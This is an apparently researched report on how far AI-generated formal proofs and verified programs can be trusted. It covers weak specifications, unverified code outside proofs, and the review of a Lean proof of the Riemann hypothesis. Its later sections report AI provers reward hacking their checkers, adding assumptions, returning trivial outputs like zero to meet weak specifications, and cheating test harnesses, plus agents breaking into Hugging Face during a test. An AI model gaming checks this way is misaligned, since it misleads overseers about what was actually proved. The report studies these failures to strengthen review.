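Comparing a solution with the original task cannot reveal a weakness in the task itself. Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand five successful solutions for each combination of language and source, after their checks had excluded bypasses and altered specifications. About 9% of the inspected solutions met a specification that was too weak, and another 15% met a poor translation of the original specification, so about a quarter were valid proofs for a task that differed from the intended one.

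Strelbytska and colleagues describe an extreme case. They translate descriptions of distributed systems from TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state may change, into Verus. One description, from a public repository, was of a protocol that a group of computers uses to elect a leader. The task was to prove that two computers never lead in the same term.

The AI prover first gave a ten-step counterexample to the property that two leaders never coexist. A second model, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible. The protocol's description required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so with three or more computers the system could never leave its starting state. The prover then proved the property. Because of a similar mistake elsewhere in the description, no computer in a group of two or more could become a candidate, so the property held simply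 because no leader could be elected.

The same project checks for such tasks simply by running Verus with an empty proof. Of the 13,608 translated tasks that its AI translator judged provable, 1,235 passed without any proof. The project set these aside as trivial or vacuous, though some may only have been easy.

### Running a postcondition as a test

Xie and colleagues built a tool, Post2Exe, that tests whether a postcondition is too weak. It turns the postcondition into an ordinary program that accepts or rejects a proposed output for a given input, then runs this program on right and wrong outputs. For the input 5, 3, 7, the postcondition `m >= 0` accepts the right answer, 7, but it also accepts 0, and one accepted wrong output is enough to show that a postcondition is too weak.

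The test is only useful if the wrong outputs are plausible. To get wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues asked a model for five subtly broken versions of each correct program and kept those that passed some tests but not all. They also used a tool to make small mechanical changes to the code, such as swapping an operator, and altered some correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1. These methods produced an average of about 2,250 wrong outputs per problem.

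Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output. Human review had already led to corrections in 45 specifications, but it missed many of the problems that testing later found. One of the 60 postconditions was for a task to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number was absent. It didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8.

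Two experts read each of the other 152 postconditions and found 13 more that were incomplete. Xie and colleagues show one correction on which the reviewers at first disagreed. The task had a solution only for certain combinations of two numbers, and the program had to return an empty list for the rest. Before the correction, the specification stated that a non-empty result implied a valid combination, but not the converse, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

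Post2Exe tests only the cases that someone supplies. The faulty postcondition `m == Largest(nums)` correctly accepts the largest number and rejects everything else on any list that contains a number of zero or more. It gives wrong results only on lists where every number is negative, so it passes any test set that has no such list, however large the set is.

The tests can't reveal an overly strict precondition either, because Xie and colleagues generate only inputs that meet it. With `requires |nums| == 1`, every test list would have one element. They therefore check preconditions separately. If P is the reference precondition and Q is the one a model wrote, they try to prove both implications:

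∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x)  and  ∀x. Q(x) ⇒ P(x).

If the first condition fails, Q excludes inputs that the program should handle. If the second fails, Q admits inputs that the task rules out. Checking these conditions requires a trusted reference, which a reviewer of new software usually doesn't have.

Finally, the tool covers hard problems less well. It could not convert 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% for hard ones, which more often use conditions that range over infinitely many values. Serbanuta and colleagues had a similar problem, as the same kind of tests could validate only 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications. For the rest they relied on reviews, some of them only of samples, which found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original.

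### What a report of "verified" should state

Vempaty and colleagues propose that anyone who reports an acceptance rate also report a structural check, such as their Level 3, or a behavioural one, such as Post2Exe, preferably both. That is a sensible minimum for a benchmark with thousands of programs. The structural figure should come with the share of programs that have any postcondition, because a name check alone would count `Adequate` as a failure.

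For a single program, the report should give the full specification, including every definition it uses, and state who wrote it. It should list every fact the verifier accepted without proof. It should also state whether anyone compared the specification and the code with the original task, how the specification was tested, and which kinds of input the tests left out.

For a small program, this takes only a few sentences. A report on `Adequate` could read: "Dafny proved that for every non-empty list of integers, the method terminates and returns a member of the list that no element exceeds. The proof contains no assumptions or axioms, and the specification is the one in the original task." An equally accurate report on `Unspecified` would be: "Dafny proved that the method terminates without crashing if the list is not empty."

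## What lies outside the verified part of a program

Dafny's proof about `Adequate` covers a method in a source file, but a user runs a whole program. Premise 5 of the assurance argument is that the program that runs matches the verified source, and a lot of unverified code can come between the two.

Suppose the program reads its list from a text file. Before `Adequate` starts, ordinary code has to turn the characters "-3, -1" into two integers. If that code drops the minus signs, the method receives 3 and 1 and returns 3. The theorem still holds, because 3 is correct for the list the method received, but the right answer for the file is −1.

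The proof also leaves out the software and hardware that the method depends on. A compiler translates the method into another language, such as Python. The translated program relies on a runtime to manage memory, an operating system to deliver the file, and a processor that works as its manual describes. A proof about a program that uses a disk or a network also needs a model, which is a hand-written description of how the disk or network behaves. If the real disk or network behaves differently, the theorem may not apply.

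The boundary of verification separates the code that has a proof from everything the proof assumes. Its position varies widely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic technique), warns that two results reported as verified can rest on very different assumptions.

### Two faults in lean-zip

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in early 2026. In the slides of a March talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The slides give the main theorem. With shorter names, it reads:

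```
theorem roundtrip (input : ByteArray) (lvl : UInt8)
    (h : input.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress input lvl) = .ok input
```

The lean-zip theorem guarantees that if a user compresses any data smaller than about 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, they get the original data back. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but a program that opens files from strangers must also handle damaged and malicious ones.

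In April, Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent, Claude, look for bugs in lean-zip (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case they led Claude to treat the code as flawless and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many automatically varied inputs to make it fail. They completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The search found two faults, and an attacker could trigger both with a 156-byte ZIP file.

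One bug in lean-zip was a denial of service in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems about it. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` tool checks the figure first.

The other was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, which let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug.

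Lean's developers released a fix on 14 April. According to the release notes for Lean version 4.29.1 (2026), the code now reports that it is out of memory instead of overflowing. The notes for the older version 4.28.1 (2026) list the same fix. The fix prevents the overflow, but lean-zip still needs its own check to reject an absurd size cleanly.

Gopinathan found no faults in the proved code in 105 million runs. This is weaker evidence for the theorems than it may seem, because the tools Claude used mainly detect crashes and memory errors. Lean already prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even without a correctness proof. To look for wrong results, a tester would have to compare lean-zip's output with the original data or with another decompressor's output.

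### Whether this was a bug in verified software

Programmers who discussed the article disagreed about its title. Critics thought it implied that Lean had accepted a wrong proof, when in fact the theorem was true and developers could fix both faults without changing the proof. They also argued that if a fault in the runtime counts as a bug in lean-zip, a fault in the operating system or the processor should count too.

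Others replied that people run the whole program. If a malicious file lets an attacker take over someone's computer, it hardly helps the owner that the overflow was in the runtime, especially if the software was advertised as free of bugs.

The critics are right that nothing went wrong with the verification. But the claim that "this program is correct for every possible input" covers the whole program, including the archive reader. The critics' case is stronger for the runtime, which lean-zip's developers didn't write. A project can state where it stopped verifying, even though there is no natural place to stop.

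Even a specialist can easily misplace the boundary between verified and unverified code. When describing the experiment, Gopinathan treats all the tested code as verified, including the ZIP handling, and only later explains that the archive reader had no theorems.

### Earlier evidence from compilers

Researchers had found similar faults long before AI wrote proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and other compilers by compiling each of many randomly generated C programs with several compilers and comparing the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

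Six bugs found in CompCert silently produced wrong programs, and all were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program treated it as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The processor allows only 16-bit numbers, from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction. The team also found a handful of crashes. But in about six years of processor time, they found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisations, the stage where they had found bugs in every other compiler they tested.

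Monniaux and Boulmé's later analysis, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), also found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the known bugs were in the last step, where unverified code expands instructions and prints them as text. For example, a faulty check for operands that shared a register led to wrong code for copying memory on four processor families. Monniaux and Boulmé note that academics give much attention to axioms and to the translation out of Rocq, although the two knew of no such bugs there. They add that systematic testing of routine code might have caught the bugs that did occur.

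CompCert's model also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, which is false in practice. In theory, an optimisation proved correct in this model could delete a programmer's check for a failed request, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

Users can reduce the risk by relying only on the proved part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that a platform for nuclear safety systems uses no CompCert extensions that lack a proof.

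### Earlier evidence from distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and is supposed to keep them consistent. The team found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
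| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the same request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. In Chapar, the verified algorithm relied on a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the shim layer used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old message could therefore overwrite newer data.

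In more than eight months of searching, the team found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. A one-year sample of 555 bugs from four unverified systems included 12 in the protocols. The comparison is rough because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products with many users. But protocols are hard to get right, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs helped.

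One crash occurred in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself for each entry missing from another server's log, and ran out of memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. By location, this would count as a crash in verified code, but Fonseca and colleagues count it among the shim-layer bugs because the proof covered the function's result and not its memory use.

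IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Fonseca's team had disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates, and added a comment to the code saying so.

### How seL4 discloses its assumptions

The developers of seL4 publish a much fuller account of what their proofs leave out. The proofs cover the kernel's C code and, on some processor architectures, the compiled binary, so users of those architectures don't have to trust the compiler or linker. The remaining assumptions include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware.

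The list also explains what some assumptions mean in practice. For example, the proof assumes that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well-behaved, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. Anyone who uses such a device must verify its driver for the proof to apply.

The developers acknowledge where the assurance is weaker. Part of the argument about virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data, depends on a hand-written list of conditions, and the proof assistant can't check whether the list is complete. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know this is false and state that the proof does not cover timing leaks.

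In *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, a developer says that the proof has to account for all the C code in the kernel. Each function has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is never called. If anything is missing, the proof fails.

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert may not combine into a guarantee about seL4 compiled with CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an objection from Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, that the two projects may not interpret C in the same way. If they don't, CompCert may correctly preserve a meaning of the program that differs from the one assumed in seL4's proof.

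### A Zstandard decoder in Lean

In July 2026, the programmer Adam Langley described using AI to prove parts of a decoder for Zstandard, another compression format. A Zstandard decoder moves through a table of numbered states. Each state gives a symbol, a number of bits to read, and a base number. The decoder adds the bits to the base number to get the next state.

Langley wrote a function that builds this table, and language models proved four properties of it in about 20 minutes, after changing the code to make it easier to reason about. As Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now*, whenever the function returns a table:

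- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states for its probability;
- every state leads only to valid states;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These properties do not determine the order of the states. If a bug swapped two rows of the table, all four properties would still hold, but the decoder would get wrong data from a file made by an ordinary Zstandard compressor. Langley also tested the function on three sample tables from the format's specification, and those tests would probably expose such a bug.

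Lean also checked proofs that the decoder never reads outside an array. But unlike lean-zip, the decoder has no proof that it recovers the original data. Langley also did not publish the code, so outsiders can't check it. The decoder is ten times slower than the standard tool, which would tempt a developer to replace parts of it with faster, unverified code. Langley tried using assembly code and proving that it matched the Lean version, but could only make this work for tiny functions.

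*Proof automation in a language* (Langley, 2026) describes an experimental programming language that requires proofs, for example that no addition overflows. Lean checks the proofs, but the language's own compiler is unverified. The compiler translates the source code twice, into conditions for Lean to check and into code for the machine to run. If the two translations give a line different meanings, the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. Langley acknowledges a "considerable trusted base" but finds it acceptable, since the alternative is an ordinary language such as C++ or Rust.

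Verus has a similar gap. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used AI agents to build verified programs that check solvers' answers, but it still relied on Verus to translate Rust into formulas correctly. To test that translation indirectly, the project made 500 small changes to verified code. Of the 492 altered versions that compiled, the project's checks caught 396, and none of the other 96 pointed to a bug in how Verus generates formulas.

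### Questions for an unfamiliar project

A reviewer can find the boundary by following one input from the moment it enters the program until a result comes out, and asking:

1. **Which functions along the way have a theorem?** Each of the others should be on a list of assumptions. This question would have exposed lean-zip's archive reader immediately.
2. **Which inputs do the theorems cover?** If there is a size limit or another precondition, some code has to enforce it, and that code may be unverified.
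3. **What turns the source code into the running program?** The answer should name the compiler, its settings and the type of processor, because a proof for one configuration may not cover another.
4. **Where does the program use code from outside the proof?** In Lean, the reviewer can search for `extern` and `implemented_by`, including in libraries. The compiler for *Vx* (2026), a new programming language, can print a list of a program's trusted code and of every fact it accepts without proof.
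5. **What does the model assume about the network, the disk and memory, and has anyone tested what happens when they misbehave?** Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that, among other things, duplicates messages and makes system calls fail. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs.
6. **What could go wrong without making any theorem false?** The program could run out of memory, take too long or leak secrets. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that cryptographic code gives correct results and doesn't crash. Its programmers wrote the code so that its timing should not reveal secrets, but the paper states that they did not prove this.

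## Whether AI systems exploit checkers, and how suspicious a reviewer should be

How much checking a proof needs depends partly on how a flaw might have got into it. The flaw could be an honest mistake, which nobody intended and nothing encouraged. It could come from a learned shortcut, a habit that training strengthened because a checker accepted the results. Or it could come from deceit, a deliberate attempt to make a reviewer believe something false.

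The file alone often doesn't show why a specification is too weak. The Dafny method `Weak` should return the largest number in a list, but its only postcondition is `m >= 0`, and it returns 0. A programmer may have forgotten the other conditions. A model may return 0 because such answers earned rewards in training. Or a system that failed at the task may have chosen the weak postcondition to hide its failure.

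DeepSeek's proofs that relied on the `apply?` defect are a real example of this ambiguity. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites them as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. But GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline*, found that the defective step in one of these proofs was a failed attempt to prove a true inequality. Rute suggested in the same discussion that the model may have mistaken the step for legitimate reasoning. Both accounts can be right, because training would have rewarded the step regardless of what led to it.

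### Random errors and optimised errors

Sampling works well for honest mistakes. If 5% of a collection's proofs contain a random error that a careful reader would notice, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had two AI auditors look for errors in the specifications of 43 software projects in Lean. The auditors tried to prove, for example, that no program could meet a specification. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 errors and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that Claude also found. If the two miss errors independently, Claude probably found about the same share of all the errors as it did of Codex's, which is 25/30. That puts the total at about 40, two more than the 38 they found between them. The estimate is rough because 16 of the errors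 were in one project. It also leaves out any error that neither auditor could have found, such as a specification that is merely too weak.

Training against a checker tends to produce the errors that the checker misses. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that its AI prover's success rate jumped after about 80 training steps. The training script checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The model had learned to add assumptions, redefine terms and use similar tricks.

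The developers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then tested a model from each training run on 1,024 problems:

| | Trained with the old check | Retrained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that passed the old check | 999 | 702 |
| Proofs that also passed the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The stricter check rejected 71% of the first model's apparent successes. Some of these may have used a forbidden feature harmlessly, but the model had clearly learned to satisfy the old check without proving the theorems. It also produced far fewer acceptable proofs than the retrained model.

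Running the old check on more proofs would not have exposed the problem, but a person who applied the stricter rules to just five of the 999 accepted proofs would have had a 99.8% chance of finding at least one bad proof. Catching optimised errors depends mainly on whether the reviewer looks at something that training did not reward.

### A Dafny model that learned to return zero

A model can learn shortcuts even if it can't alter the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each task consisted of an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training, with eight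 attempts at each task per round, and kept 265 for testing.

A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It scored 0 if neither was true, if it changed a precondition or postcondition, or if it contained an obvious way to bypass verification, such as `assume false`.

The average score on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that compiled but didn't verify also earned some credit, so the score isn't a pass rate. We can work out from the peak score that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. The lower figure assumes that all the others compiled.

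Tan then inspected the outputs for the five test tasks that the system had logged. The verified programs were often very short, and the model settled into repeating nearly the same ones. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's entire solution was:

```
result := 0;
```

In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer as a·b − a − b + 1, and the model simply called that function.

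Tan treats both as "specification hacking", but they matter to a reviewer in different ways. The Cowbell program is useless despite its proof, while the farm program gives the right answer if the formula is right. The farm program's shortcut is a problem for training, because the model earned full marks without having to work anything out.

Dafny was correct in both cases. It checks whether a program meets the written specification, and zero is not negative. The protections against tampering hadn't failed either, because the model had left the specification unchanged. The specification itself was wrong, and the reward trained the model to exploit the error.

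Tan tried to fix this by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues on difficulty, how faithfully the specification expressed the English description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Tan kept 1,149 of them. When the small model trained on the filtered set, its average test score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

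A larger model, which had up to four attempts and received Dafny's error messages between them, did better, solving 31.1% of the test tasks by the end of training. Tan cautions that this result doesn't isolate the benefit of feedback, since the model, the reward and the training system had all changed. In the logged test runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the original score came from shortcuts. The drop after filtering doesn't show it either, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources. The filter itself depends on a model's judgment of fidelity.

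Frontier models also take advantage of gaps in specifications. One project in *Vero* assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original program uses an efficient but complicated method. GPT-5.5, at two effort settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced that method with a search through every possible assignment. The search is much easier to prove correct, but 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments. The specification required the lowest-cost assignment but set no time limit. The agents were free to choose the method, so this wasn't cheating, but Ye and colleagues note that the program would be unusable in production.

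### How much hostility to assume

The Lean manual advises treating unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, which seems to conflict with Breitner's report that he has not seen an agent exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. He calls the worry about sneaky agents theoretical and the apparent examples "publicity stunts". But he took the kernel bugs seriously enough to build a verified checker.

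*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, part of an essay published on the forum LessWrong by January 2026, offers a third view. It argues that people designed proof assistants for cooperative users. For example, the proof assistant ACL2 has a command that lets users take responsibility for soundness themselves, and a file that uses it can prove 1 + 1 = 3. A person who receives such a file from a colleague may read it carefully and trust the colleague's intentions. The essay's authors think we should instead assume the file comes from an AI with a tendency to reward hack. They admit they can't think of a case in which an obscure proof of `False` helped an AI mislead someone.

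The essay is right about much of Lean's design, since a file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. But that doesn't rule out a proof assistant that withstands hostile input. Lean's developers built a tool called comparator for hostile submissions, and after the essay was written, Lean began shipping with verified kernels.

Breitner's observation is compatible with the Meituan result, because that model exploited a weak training script and not a bug in Lean. The `apply?` proofs come closer to a counterexample, because the defect was in Lean itself and nobody had asked the model to use it, though there is no evidence that the model was looking for a bug. Breitner also can't see what happens in companies' private training runs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, von Hippel points out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company was deliberately looking for all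 the soundness bugs it reported, or whether a model found some while reward hacking.

Research teams have had enough trouble with the software around the proof assistant to justify the manual's caution. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents using Rocq and Lean sometimes try to cheat the test software into recording a success. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), who tested nine frontier models in *AutoformBench*, consider strict checking necessary to stop models from making a task trivial by redefining its mathematical objects. These reports justify treating the files as hostile but don't establish that the models intend to deceive anyone.

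Von Hippel also cites an incident outside mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He concludes that we can no longer rule out deliberate misbehaviour by agents under pressure from reinforcement learning. However, those agents were already doing a hacking task, so the incident is weaker evidence about an agent that has only been asked for a proof.

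### What would settle the question

Von Hippel has bet $256 against a Lean programmer named Thomas on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. The proof counts only if it passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

Thomas is betting against this, although he too expects AI systems to cheat. He thinks exploits are fragile and tend to fail when someone examines them in a new way. For example, Lean's front end rejects the malformed definition behind the false Collatz proof. Von Hippel thinks models are improving quickly and that a sufficiently clever exploit could be very well hidden.

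The bet is a good test of how well experts can detect flaws, but a poor test of whether agents exploit Lean unprompted. Von Hippel could win because of an honest mistake in the theorem statement, and Thomas would win if a proof contained an exploit that nobody found.

A more direct test would be to give agents false statements to prove, without mentioning bugs, and record everything they do. GasStationManager proposed adding such statements, called canaries, to training. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker or its setup must be faulty. Rute objected that a model may not try to prove something obviously false, so the statements would have to look plausible.

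If an agent got a proof of a correctly stated canary accepted by exploiting Lean rather than the surrounding script, Breitner's observation would no longer hold. If 3,000 independent attempts produced no exploit, we could be about 95% confident that the exploit rate was below 1 in 1,000 for that model in that setting. A stronger model or a larger reward could change the result. GasStationManager also worries that developers who discard every model a canary catches may select for models that avoid canaries.

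Even a successful exploit would not prove deceit. For that, we would want evidence of concealment, such as an agent identifying the flaw in its working notes but presenting the proof as valid in its final report.

### What a stricter check costs

A reviewer doesn't have to settle the question of intent before choosing a check. Let p be the chance that the weaker check accepts a bad proof that the stricter one would reject. If a false acceptance costs L and the stricter check costs an extra c, the stricter check is worthwhile when

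p × L > c.

Suppose writing a challenge file takes $100 of an expert's time, and retracting a false result would cost $50,000. The stricter check then pays for itself if p is above 0.2%. The threshold is much lower if the challenge file already exists, because the remaining cost is mostly computer time.

Benchmarks are in this position, and several now use comparator routinely. Arnal and colleagues allow each model to spend up to $200 per problem, then run comparator on its submission and recheck successful proofs with nanoda. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, accepts only proofs that pass comparator.

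The benefit of a stricter check depends on how good the existing one is. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, normally uses SafeVerify, another tool designed to catch cheating, but it also rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions on 492 conjectures with comparator. The results differed only for submissions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and for two valid proofs that SafeVerify had rejected because it ran out of resources. Replacing one strict tool with another changed little, whereas Meituan's stricter check overturned most of a weak script's verdicts.

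Strict rules can also reject legitimate proofs. The system in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* forbids extra imports because they can hide redefinitions, but a legitimate proof may need another part of the library. A reviewer can ask the author to revise such a proof, which usually does less harm than accepting a false one.

False acceptances are especially harmful in training because each one also trains the model to repeat the trick. Rigorous checks are slow, so Rute proposed using a fast check during training, rechecking some proofs more rigorously from time to time, and applying the rigorous check to all final results. A sudden jump in the success rate, like the one Meituan saw, is a good reason to run the rigorous check immediately.

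Proof checking could not have caught the Cowbell program, so a reviewer with a spare hour should examine the specification before checking the proof with a sixth kernel.

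## How large AI-generated proofs were reviewed

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to trust AI-written Lean projects with millions of lines of code. They checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly in about a day. Many of the results OpenAI released in October have not had a comparable review.

### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, Buzzard explained on Xena how to interpret a claim that "the proof is checked in Lean". Some people conclude from such a claim that the result is definitely correct. Others dismiss it because Lean has had soundness bugs and AI systems cheat. Buzzard disagrees with both, and proposes four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially if an AI wrote it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them together with the tools that Buzzard recommends. They correspond closely to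 the premises of the assurance argument:

| Question | Premise | How a reviewer can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | 1 | Have someone who knows Lean and the subject read it |
| Does the code compile? | Part of 4 | Build it on a large enough machine |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | 2 and 3 | Run `lake comparator`, which also checks the axioms |
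| Does the proof exploit a kernel bug? | 4 | Run `lake comparator --paranoid`, which uses several kernels |

Premise 5 doesn't apply here because it concerns only software. Successful compilation establishes little by itself, since a project full of `sorry` also compiles. But compiling the project can be a serious obstacle for an outsider, who may not have a computer with enough memory.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

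The Riemann hypothesis, formulated in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Alpöge released only the Lean code and chose not to publish his prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

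The next day, volunteers certified the proof in a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement answers Buzzard's four questions in turn.

For premise 1, they could rely on a definition that Mathlib already contained and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. Slightly adapted, it reads:

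```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, then the real part of z is 1/2, apart from two excluded cases. The first is the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have always left out. The second is z = 1, where the function has no ordinary value but Lean has to assign one. The statement isn't vacuous, because many known zeros meet all the conditions.

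Robin's inequality provides another check on premise 1. It is an upper bound on the sum of a whole number's divisors, and it holds for every number above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive the inequality, and that the result passed a full comparator run. A reviewer can understand the inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function, so a proof of it would support the Riemann hypothesis even if that definition contained a mistake.

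### Building and comparing

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file, the plain-data version of the proof that independent checkers read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the file's hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. If hostile code had altered the file on one machine, that machine's hash would not have matched the others. Matching hashes can't rule out code that alters every build in the same way, so the kernels still had to check the export file, which contains no code that could interfere with them.

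For premise 2, the volunteers wrote a challenge file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the verified kernel con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, since an altered Mathlib could have given `RiemannHypothesis` a different meaning.

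For premise 3, `#print axioms` listed only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no `sorry` and doesn't use native evaluation. The absence of native evaluation matters because the project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the faulty string function behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That fault could be exploited only through native evaluation.

### Which checkers had finished

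Premise 4 took longest to check. By the evening of 20 November, Lean's official kernel had replayed every compiled file, and two independent kernels, Nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the full export. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche just over 3 minutes on 64.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its type definitions, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. A reviewer who recorded only "did not pass" could easily have mistaken either problem for a rejection of the proof.

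The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, a day after the certification, neither the official kernel's run on the export nor the official comparator run on the main proof had finished. The statement may refer to the replay of the compiled files. Hostile code can forge compiled files, so the replay is weaker protection against it, and at that point the protection came mainly from the independent kernels. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for comparator.

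On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed comparator with all six kernels after five hours. He ran comparator without its sandbox because his computers didn't allow it, but Sutherland ran it with the sandbox and got the same result. The shorter version proves exactly the same statements as the original, so those statements no longer depend on the unfinished runs.

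Claude had a part in almost every stage of this review. It helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and con-ron under supervision, and ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks through Anthropic's coding tool. Readers don't have to trust Claude's account of the results, because the reviewers published commands, logs and hashes that anyone can use to repeat the checks, and the official kernel and nanoda don't come from Claude.

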